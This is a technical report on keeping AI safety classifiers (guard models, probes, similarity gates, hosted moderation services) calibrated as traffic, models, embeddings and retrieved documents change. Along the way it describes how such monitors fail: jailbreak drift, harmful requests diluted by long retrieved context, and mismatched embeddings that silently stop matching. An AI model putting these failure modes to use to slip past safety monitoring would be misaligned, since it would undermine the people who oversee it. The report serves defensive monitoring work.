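# Monitoring distribution shift in deployed AI safety gates

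## What a safety gate measures and what can change

A safety gate is a classifier that scores the inputs or outputs of an AI system, combined with a rule that uses the score to block, flag or pass each one. Companies run these gates on chatbots and agents to catch requests for help with weapons, fraud or hacking, and answers that would provide it. Usually the gate blocks or flags every item that scores at or above a fixed cutoff. Engineers choose the cutoff using stored data from one period and one version of each model involved. The traffic and the models later change, but the cutoff stays the same. Monitoring for distribution shift means checking whether live traffic and its scores still resemble the data used to set the cutoff, and whether the gate's error rates still hold.

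### One item through a gate

Suppose a user asks a company's assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The assistant's software looks up two safety pages and adds them to the request, and the model writes an answer. The gate may score the question, the pages and the answer together. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) defines the item being scored as the prompt paired with the model's response, where the prompt includes the user's message and any context the application has added.

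The gate then converts the text into an internal representation, or embedding, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A scoring function reduces the embedding to one score, say 0.31. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful, though the score need not be a probability. With a cutoff of 0.80, this text passes. Had it scored 0.85, the application would have refused, stopped the answer midway or sent the conversation to a human reviewer.

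Production gates often repeat these steps many times. *PGuard* (2026), a gate from Alibaba, computes a probability for each risk category at each token (word fragment) of a conversation. It has separate cutoffs for each category, for prompts and responses, and for text with and without images. The application using the gate determines what happens to flagged content. A gate like this has dozens of cutoffs, and any one can become outdated while the others still work.

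### Four common designs

A guard model is a language model trained to classify another model's prompts and responses. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, takes the forbidden categories as part of its prompt. Later guard models can also check an answer while it is being generated. The streaming version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) checks the user's prompt and then every token of the response.

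A probe needs far less compute to run. It is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes as input the guarded model's hidden state, the intermediate numbers that model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Some gates combine a probe with a separate guard model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic use a probe to screen every exchange (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides those cases.

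Similarity gates need no training of their own. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, embed each query and compare it with a fixed list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. The score is the highest cosine similarity (closeness in direction) to any prompt on the list:

s(x) = max over c in the list of f(x) · c

f(x) is the query's embedding and c is the embedding of a listed prompt, both scaled to length one. Software developers also use this comparison to decide, for example, whether a stored answer fits a new question. The audit in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found nine gates of this pattern, with cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95.

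Finally, an operator can use a classifier hosted by another company. OpenAI's Moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes-or-no result. The operator can set a custom cutoff for the scores but has no control over the model that produces them.

### Choosing the cutoff

Four rates describe a gate at a given cutoff. Prevalence is the true share of traffic that is harmful under the operator's written policy. Recall is the share of harmful items that the gate flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

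Operators commonly start from the false-positive rate they can tolerate, because each false flag denies a user an answer or takes up a reviewer's time. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, score a stored set of harmless prompts and set the cutoff at the lowest score that would flag at most 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, the cutoff is near the tenth-highest score. They don't use harmful prompts to set the cutoff, so this procedure doesn't control recall. Alanova and colleagues do take recall into account. Among the cutoffs that flag at most 1% of harmless validation items, they pick the one that catches the most harmful items. Kramár and colleagues set no hard limit on false positives. They minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks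 are very rare.

All these methods depend on a few high-scoring items. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, API7's guide to its gateway software, sets the cutoff at the lowest value that refuses at most two of 40 harmless test requests (5%). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless cases are needed to guarantee a false-positive limit with 95% confidence. If a gate flags only inputs that score above the highest of m independent harmless cases, its true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if all m cases fell in the lower 95% of harmless scores. The probability of that is at most 0.95^m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. For a limit of 0.5%, the same formula requires 598 cases.

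The guarantee holds only if future harmless requests come from the same distribution as the stored cases. This assumes that people keep sending the same mix of harmless requests and that the system keeps giving the same request the same score. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. Gao calculates that if a gate checks each task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, 40.1% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

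### A worked example

The rest of this report uses an invented gate as its baseline. It screens 1,000,000 conversations a day and scores each one once. Prevalence is 0.2%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 0.2% of 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| True flags | 90% of 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 2,000 − 1,800 | 200 |
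| Harmless conversations | 1,000,000 − 2,000 | 998,000 |
| False flags | 0.5% of 998,000 | 4,990 |
| All flags | 1,800 + 4,990 | 6,790 |

The flag rate, the share of all traffic at or above the cutoff, is 0.679%. Precision is 1,800 / 6,790, or about 26.5%. The gate flags only one harmless conversation in 200, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so nearly three in four flags are false.

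Real gates with a narrow scope can flag less. The first version of Anthropic's gate, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran its successor in shadow mode, scoring live conversations without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

The operator can read only the total traffic and the 6,790 flags in the example directly from the logs. Human reviewers have to label the flagged conversations to separate true flags from false ones. The 200 misses are among the 993,210 conversations that passed, about one in 5,000. Sandoval and Topcu point out that harm a classifier misses appears as passed traffic and doesn't change the block count.

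### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians sort changes in data by which probabilities move. Let X be the item and Y its label, harmful or harmless. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Write P₀ for the distribution when the operator set the cutoff and P₁ for the distribution now.

Covariate shift means P₁(X) ≠ P₀(X) while P₁(Y | X) = P₀(Y | X). The mix of items changes, but the correct label for any given item stays the same. Suppose that during exam season, 20,000 conversations a day with nursing students asking about lethal drug doses replace other harmless traffic. The gate flags 10% of them because they resemble requests it should catch.

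Label shift, also called prior probability shift, means P₁(Y) ≠ P₀(Y) while P₁(X | Y) = P₀(X | Y). Harmful items become more or less common, but the mix of items within each label stays the same. If prevalence doubles to 0.4% with the same kinds of attempt, the gate receives 4,000 harmful conversations a day. Pure label shift doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate, because each is a share within one label and so depends only on P(X | Y) and the gate. It does change precision and the number of misses.

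Concept drift means the correct label for the same item has changed, so P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₀(Y | X). Suppose the operator forbids advice on tampering with electricity meters, which the old policy allowed. Users hold 1,000 such conversations a day, and the gate flags five of them, its usual rate for harmless traffic.

| | Flags per day | Flag rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Misses per day |
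|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,790 | 0.679% | 90% | 0.50% | 26.5% | 200 |
| Nursing students (covariate shift) | 8,690 | 0.869% | 90% | 0.69% | 20.7% | 200 |
| Prevalence doubles (label shift) | 8,580 | 0.858% | 90% | 0.50% | 42.0% | 400 |
| New rule on meters (concept drift) | 6,790 | 0.679% | 60.2% | 0.50% | 26.6% | 1,195 |

The students and the doubling of harm look almost the same on a chart of the flag rate. The new rule cuts recall by a third but causes no visible change in the chart.

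Sources define these terms differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires P(X) to stay fixed in concept shift, as it does in the meter example, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also allows P(X) to change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) counts any change in P(X) as covariate drift and calls the drift "pure" only when P(Y | X) stays constant. Pure cases are mostly a convenience for analysis. According to *Distribution Shift*, the manual of the data-testing library DataEval, real events often involve all three kinds of shift at once.

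### Risk change and measurement drift

When a safety gate's numbers change, its operator needs to know whether the risk has changed too. A risk change is a change in how much harm people attempt, what kind of harm they attempt, or how much gets through the gate. Measurement drift is a change in scores or labels caused by the measuring system rather than the traffic.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) addresses the same problem by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. The scan X is an imperfect measurement of Z. A change in the patients changes P(Z). A new scanner changes P(X | Z), which the paper calls acquisition shift, and a new grading policy or less experienced annotators change P(Y | X), which it calls annotation shift. For a gate, Z is what the user is actually trying to do, X is the representation the gate scores, and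 Y is the label a reviewer assigns.

This division cuts across the previous one. Each of the three shifts can come from the world or from the instruments:

| | Risk change | Measurement drift |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Attackers switch from phishing emails to malware | A new embedding model turns the same texts into different numbers |
| Label shift | The share of harmful attempts doubles | Reviewers draw more of their labelled sample from user complaints |
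| Concept drift | A harmless product name becomes slang for a drug | New labellers apply the same written policy more strictly |

The top right cell fits the table's categories least well. A new embedding model changes P(X) only if X is the text's embedding, because the texts don't change. It will usually change P(Y | X) too, since a region of the embedding space that held harmless texts may now hold harmful ones.

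Some events are neither measurement drift nor a risk change. The nursing students are a real change in traffic, but nobody attempts more harm and no more harm gets through. Updating the model behind a probe can be both, because the probe's scores move, which is measurement drift, and the new model may answer dangerous questions that the old one refused, which is a risk change.

### What can change

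Users and topics change with every new feature, market and news story. The length and language of requests matter as much as their subject. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to very long ones. In API7's tests of one embedding model, the median score of harmful requests fell from 0.487 to 0.378 when the requests were in Chinese and the list of examples was in English. Unlike other users, attackers adapt to the gate, and may split a request that failed in one message across several harmless-looking turns. Retrieved documents can change a score even when the user has typed nothing new, because an edited help page or the output of a new tool becomes part of the item being scored.

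The system's components can also change. Updating the guarded model alters the input to any probe attached to it. In the worst case Shire and Kim measured, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% with the cutoff unchanged. A similarity gate depends in the same way on its embedding model. API7 reports that a cutoff of 0.55 passes every harmless test request under one embedding model and refuses 55% of them under another. The gate itself changes when its owner retrains it or edits its list of examples. If the gate is a hosted service, the provider decides when to update it, and OpenAI says it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously.

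The standard of judgement can also change. When an operator rewrites the policy, a gate with fixed weights and a fixed prompt keeps applying the old one, and Sandoval and Topcu note that the policy a classifier learned in training may never have matched the operator's. Labelling can also change when labellers receive new instructions or are replaced by other people or a language model. Sandoval and Topcu compared a language model's labels with human labels on two datasets. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.838 on one and 0.766 on the other, so an operator who replaced human labellers with such a model would see measured error rates change even if the traffic stayed the same.

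## Why a fixed cutoff goes stale

A cutoff of 0.80 works as long as most harmful items score above 0.80 and nearly all harmless ones score below it. Changes to the traffic, the gate version, the embeddings or the retrieved documents can each break that condition. The strongest evidence concerns updates to the model underlying a probe. In the most alarming result, a tiny change in the embeddings made a safety classifier no better than chance, but that result comes from a simulation with serious problems.

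### New traffic and new attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. To measure how a jailbreak detector ages, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand. They reconstructed the other 3,000 from archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, drawing ten a day from its 76 usable entries. Each draw was equally likely to favour the entries with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest.

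Piet and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the first month of data and did not update it afterward. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In the terms used above, this is covariate shift, because they assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, though they call it concept drift.

A decline of this size is hard to see from the logs. If the gate in the worked example lost the same 5.3 points of recall, it would catch 1,694 harmful conversations a day instead of 1,800 and miss 306 instead of 200, but the flag rate would fall only from 0.679% to 0.668%.

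The frozen detector's performance declined only modestly. In the last month, it still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A gate could do worse on live traffic. The dataset covers only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests, and the same texts recur for months because 3,000 of the examples come from 76 entries. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, while real attackers see which messages fail. Because the 94.5% figure holds the false-positive rate constant, it measures how well the old detector still separated jailbreaks from harmless messages, not how a frozen cutoff would have affected harmless users.

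Piet and colleagues also tried retraining without new human labels. Each week the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and they used those labels to train its successor on everything collected so far. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole period was 95.8% for the frozen detector and 99.7% for the retrained one, the same as with retraining on human labels. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so most of each week's new ones were similar enough to older ones for the current detector to label them correctly.

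With less to start from, it worked less well. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Frozen detector | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

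At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector that started from one week of labels and then retrained weekly on its own labels had slightly lower recall than the frozen detector (97.5% against 98.0%). Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about also reduced recall, from 99.8% to 97.8%.

Sudden change is a bigger problem for this method. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two families of machine-generated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Of the attempts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% in one family and 14% in the other. A detector that labels its own training data would label the rest harmless and train on those wrong labels.

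Ordinary product changes can shift traffic just as abruptly. When a company starts accepting whole documents, its inputs get longer overnight. Simple versions of the Google DeepMind probes mentioned earlier missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest.

### A new version of the gate

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its hosted moderation model, so it warns that custom policies built on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time". The company was more reassuring when it launched the current model in September 2024. Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new scores tracked the probability of a violation more closely and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". There is little public evidence either way. OpenAI's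 *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still describes the 2024 release, and its test results date from launch.

At least one customer had trouble moving to that release. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a developer posting as adharbertwork describes screening a few thousand items a day with custom cutoffs set for the previous model. About ten items a day were over the cutoff under the old model, and about 1,000 were in tests of the new one. Another user replied that the new model's scores are on a different scale and that old cutoffs don't carry over. This is a single undated complaint, but reusing old cutoffs is an easy mistake to make.

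The best-documented case is an older one involving Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues took a public dataset of about 100,000 sentences, each split into an opening, which researchers use as a prompt, and a continuation. The dataset's Perspective scores dated from before September 2020, and in February 2023 the team sent the same texts through the service again.

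The number of openings above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Scores for full sentences shifted even more. The dataset's creators had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, but after rescoring, 5,228 were in the top quarter and 48,600 were in the bottom one. A gate with its cutoff at 0.75 would have acted on about five times as many of these sentences in 2020 as in 2023.

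Rescoring also changed comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly by how often they produced text that Perspective scored as toxic. It kept the scores each model received when it joined, so the ranking compared some models by one version of Perspective and others by another. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The scores of recently added models did not change.

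Jigsaw had a reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the trouble was that users couldn't stay on a fixed version and had no changelog. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce all of them. If scores fell one week, anyone who had stored only the scores couldn't tell whether the texts were less toxic or the model had become more lenient. Anyone who had also stored the texts could have found out by scoring the same ones again.

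Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, raise a second problem with its scores. Jigsaw scaled them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 0.2% of messages in production are toxic and nothing else differs, the same score means odds of about 4 to 499, or a 0.8% chance. A cutoff that looks strict on a balanced dataset can therefore produce mostly false flags in production, even before anything drifts.

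Perspective API is also shutting down. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026, and users who need to migrate will get no direct help. An operator moving to another classifier has to choose a new cutoff, and can score the same traffic with both systems only until that date. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so operators can still make some comparisons afterwards.

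### A simulated collapse

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very small change in embeddings, such as a new model version might cause, is enough to ruin a safety classifier's performance.

They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and computed an embedding for each with a small Qwen language model. They scaled every embedding to length one and trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They then altered the test embeddings and applied the unchanged classifier to them. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. ROC-AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90 and fell to 0.50, the score expected from random guessing, while the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of its errors, the classifier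 was more than 80% confident.

Accuracy and confidence can diverge because logistic regression computes confidence from how far the weighted sum is from zero, in either direction. Random noise can move a comment's sum from well above zero to well below it, which flips the label but leaves the confidence about the same. An operator who watched only mean confidence could therefore miss a serious failure, and this is true even if the study's other findings are wrong.

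The main claim is much weaker because Sahoo and colleagues added artificial noise to the embeddings of a single model version instead of testing a real model update. They concede in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. They also say they don't know how large real drift is in production.

The noise was also far larger than they describe. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree in the embedding. But in the main version of the test, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the smaller embeddings have 896 coordinates. The length of the whole noise vector is about

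0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The original embedding has length one, and random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to it. Noise of length 0.60 therefore turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. The figure of one degree would be right if the entire noise vector had a length of 0.02. The reported ROC-AUC of 0.50 was at a noise level of 0.028 per dimension, which turns each comment's embedding by about 40 degrees in a different random direction.

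Even so, their own theory doesn't predict a collapse. They estimate that a typical comment's weighted sum is about 1 away from zero and that noise at level 0.02 adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the noise is normally distributed, it flips about 5% of decisions. The loss could be larger because the classifier rescales each coordinate before using it, which can magnify the noise, but they don't work out how much larger.

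The second version of the test is harder to explain. Here Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to every embedding. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, adding a vector v of length one, scaled by σ, to an embedding z gives

w · (z + σv) + b = (w · z + b) + σ(w · v)

The last term is the same for every comment, so all the scores move together. Their order stays the same, and ROC-AUC doesn't change. Scaling the result back to length one disturbs this only slightly. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all their types of drift, including this one, brought ROC-AUC down to roughly 0.46 to 0.52 at the highest level. These results are inconsistent with the equations, so until someone reproduces the experiment, it is poor evidence that small updates destroy a classifier's ability to separate harmful comments from harmless ones.

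Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes toxic text harder to detect. They compared an untuned 0.6-billion-parameter model with a tuned 4-billion-parameter one, so the difference in size could explain the result.

### When every score moves together

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it can make a fixed cutoff unsuitable. Suppose the harmless and harmful scores in the worked example follow two different normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score up or down by half a standard deviation and the operator keeps the old cutoff.

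| Change in every score | Flag rate | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68% | 0.50% | 90% | 26.5% | 200 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 2.08% | 1.90% | 96.3% | 9.2% | 75 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.26% | 0.11% | 78.3% | 60% | 434 |

ROC-AUC is 0.997 in all three rows. Reviewers soon notice the upward shift because they get three times as many flags, nearly all of them false. The downward shift lets twice as many harmful conversations through, but it looks like an improvement because the queue shrinks and most of the flags in it are correct.

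### Real updates to the model behind a probe

Shire and Kim trained a linear probe on one version of a public language model, set the cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same prompts through the next version. They ran this test 18 times, covering 16 real updates. ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. With the cutoff unchanged, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven.

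The rise to 15.12% mentioned earlier came from replacing Mistral-7B's base model with its instruction-tuned version. The same update was tested on 250 harmless questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The share flagged by a probe in the middle of the network rose from 5.3% to 48%. In all ten tests where false positives at least doubled, recall also rose, because harmful prompts scored higher too. The one failure in the other direction came from a routine version change, Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.1 to 0.2. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but ROC-AUC only went from 0.978 to 0.973, so an operator who checked only ROC-AUC would have approved the update.

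Shire and Kim then tested whether a simple change in the scores could explain the damage. They shifted and rescaled the old harmless scores to match the mean and standard deviation measured after the update, and counted how many now passed the cutoff. This predicted the true change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, while matching only the mean did so in 73%. In the 22 comparisons where the false-positive rate had moved substantially, the figures were 77% and 41%. Updates therefore mostly shift and rescale the scores, and the shift alone explains only part of the change.

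These results may not be typical of production. Eight of the eleven failures come from the first half of the study, where most updates replaced a base model with a chat model and the researchers fed both raw text without the formatting that chat models expect. A company running an assistant is more likely to replace one chat model with the next. In the second half, which is closer to that situation, three of nine tests failed, and in two of those three the prompt format also changed. Four later rounds of training on already tuned models changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. All the models were public and had at most nine billion parameters.

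The content of an update seems to matter more than the length of the training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a general instruction dataset and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After only 25 training steps on the safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for the general data. Training for 400 steps didn't raise it further. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful, though they haven't shown that this is the cause. If they are right, a company that makes its model safer could also give its reviewers many more false flags to check.

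Some researchers have found that fine-tuning also damages the ranking. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, left most probes working, while lightweight fine-tuning often made them stale. The median fall in ROC-AUC after such fine-tuning was about 0.037, against 0.009 in Shire and Kim's runs. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes lost on average 5 to 10 points out of 100 when the underlying model was fine-tuned to refuse more. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the differences, because the studies used different models, data and tasks. Duan's explanation for the damage is that the fine-tuned model usually still holds the information the probe needs, but in a slightly different direction from the one the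 probe reads.

Even a large rotation of the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one can be harmless. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which was trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet ROC-AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of 2,474 prompts.

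Geometry partly explains this. If a direction turns by an angle θ, a probe that still points the old way keeps cos θ of the gap between the two groups, or about 0.82 at 35°. The probes in the distilled models kept more, between 0.88 and 0.98. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions along which prompts hardly differ.

His measurements are also relevant to the simulated collapse. Distillation moved the activations for individual prompts by the equivalent of a 16 to 38 degree rotation, about as much as the random noise that Sahoo and colleagues added, but the probes still worked. The angles aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different models and measured at different places in the network. The outcomes probably differ so much because a real update moves similar texts in similar ways, while the simulation moved each one at random.

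Tsatsos's results don't show that an old cutoff would have held, because he judged the probes mainly by ROC-AUC. Shire and Kim note that once his probes were applied to the distilled models, they flagged more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful at the default cutoff. Together, the studies of real updates suggest that a probe often still ranks inputs well on a new model version but often needs a new cutoff.

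### Similarity cutoffs after an embedding upgrade

A similarity gate can also fail when the operator upgrades the embedding model for new queries but keeps the old embeddings for the stored list of unsafe prompts. *IVF-TQ* (2026), a paper about searching large collections of embeddings, reports that the old and new embeddings of the same passage had a cosine similarity of 0.51 when the two models were from the same family and 0.24 when they were from different families.

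If a user sends an unsafe prompt from the list word for word, the similarity is exactly 1 when the same embedding model is used on both sides. With the two related models it would be somewhere near 0.51, so a cutoff of 0.80 would let the prompt through. The old and new embeddings contain the same number of values, so the software raises no error while the flag rate drops toward zero.

Re-embedding the whole list with the new model fixes the exact matches but not the cutoff, because texts that are similar but not identical can score quite differently under the new model. In API7's test, the list and the requests were always embedded with the same model, yet the same cutoff still refused no harmless requests under one model and 55% under another.

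Re-embedding a large collection can be slow and expensive, so some engineers convert new embeddings into approximations of the old ones instead. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained a small function to do this, and searches using it recovered 95% to 99% of the recall that full re-embedding gave. Recall measures whether the right items rank among the top results, but a gate depends on the value of the top score. The function could preserve nearly all of the ranking and still lower every similarity by 0.05, which matters when many items score close to the cutoff. Neither paper tests a safety gate.

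### New documents in the item being scored

Assistants that look up documents usually search an index and add the few pages that best match the question, so a new page can change what the gate reads.

The question about cleaning products scored 0.31, but that score may rise if the company adds a chemical safety sheet to its help pages. The sheet matches the question well, so the software retrieves it in place of one of the two earlier pages. The gate then scores the same question alongside a detailed description of the toxic gases the products give off. Edits to existing pages, or a new search method that ranks them differently, can have the same effect.

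Added text can also hide a harmful request. Some probes average the model's hidden states over every token they process, as Shire and Kim's did in the first half of their study. If a 20-token question arrives with 980 tokens of documents, the question makes up only 2% of the average. A gate with a length limit might miss the question entirely if the documents come first. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation left out.

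*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) provides direct evidence. Researchers gave guard models the same queries and answers with different numbers of retrieved documents, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Even one document changed a significant share of the verdicts, and further documents changed few more. When the researchers attached harmless documents to unsafe queries, their measure of how often verdicts changed for the worse rose with the number of documents for some guard models. It went from 50.4% with one document to 75.1% with ten for Llama Guard 3, and from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4.

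That experiment compares different contexts at one moment. It doesn't follow a gate while its document collection grows, so the size of the effect in a live system is unknown, but it could matter. Suppose that 50,000 harmless conversations a day in the worked example retrieve the same page, and that an edit to the page raises their false-positive rate from 0.5% to 3%. The gate then produces 1,250 extra false flags a day, which raises the overall flag rate from 0.679% to 0.804%. That is most of the way to the 0.858% it would reach if harmful attempts had doubled.

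### How each change looks and how fast it arrives

Only the speed for attacks in this table comes from measurements over time. The others are based on how companies usually release changes.

| Cause | Visible sign | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Users bring new topics, languages or lengths of text | The flag rate moves in one market, feature or subject | Weeks to months, or overnight after a product launch |
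| Attackers change their methods | Very little in the flag rate; misses appear only in labelled samples or outside reports | Months in the 2023 data; at once for a new kind of attack |
| A provider retrains a hosted gate | The same stored texts get different scores | Overnight, sometimes without notice |
| A provider closes a hosted gate | Requests to the service fail | On an announced date |
| The operator updates the model behind a probe | The flag rate jumps or drops on the day of the release | Immediate |
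| The operator upgrades an embedding model | Similarity scores move together; if the stored list keeps its old embeddings, exact copies of listed prompts stop matching | Immediate |
| Someone adds or edits retrieved documents | The flag rate moves only in conversations that use those documents | As soon as the search index updates |

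## Recording a calibration snapshot

A calibration snapshot is a dated, versioned record of a gate's cutoff and of its scores and error rates on stored data. Operators need this record of how the gate behaved when the cutoff was chosen to tell whether the cutoff is out of date. They should take a snapshot at launch and another whenever they change the gate or anything that supplies its input.

### What to store

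| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Versions | The gate, the guarded model, the embedding model, the gate's prompt and the written policy, plus any length limit and any formula that rescales the scores |
| Rule | Every cutoff, and what the application does with a flagged item |
| Live scores | A random sample with the date, language and product feature of each item |
| Anchor set | A frozen set of labelled items, with the score each one received |
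| Error rates | Recall and false-positive rate on the anchor set, with the counts behind them and 95% intervals |
| Calibration curve | The share of harmful items in each band of scores |

Prompt and policy versions are easy to leave out of a snapshot because the gate's weights don't change with them. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a rule that lets a guard model decide a case only if its confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. Without calibration, the same model would have sent most cases to review when it had to judge agents' actions or apply a policy written into its prompt.

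For a hosted gate, the operator should record the dated version name, since a name ending in "latest" can point to a different model next month. The provider's published results rarely replace the operator's own measurements. For example, OpenAI gives one accuracy figure per category for its moderation model, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each figure summarises precision across all possible cutoffs, so an operator can't use it to work out what a cutoff of 0.80 would catch.

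At four bytes each, a full day's scores in the worked example take up only 4 MB, so the operator can keep all of them. Conversations are larger and far more sensitive, but an operator can rescore only the texts it has kept, as the Perspective case showed. A small sample, held under the company's privacy rules, is enough for rescoring.

### How many anchor items

The size of the anchor set limits how precisely it can measure an error rate. For a rate p and a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

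n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001², or about 19,100 harmless items. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 3 points takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 harmful items. In the worked example, these margins still leave wide daily ranges of about 3,990 to 5,990 false flags and 140 to 260 misses.

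The harmless set has to be large because the estimate depends on the few items that reach the cutoff, about 96 of 19,100. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a quicker rule for low rates, n ≈ 4 / (r²p), where n is the number of items, p is the rate, and r is the margin as a fraction of the rate. For a rate of 0.5% and a margin of one fifth of that rate, the rule gives 20,000 items. Estimating a false-positive rate as low as the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report would take 200,000 harmless items at the same relative margin.

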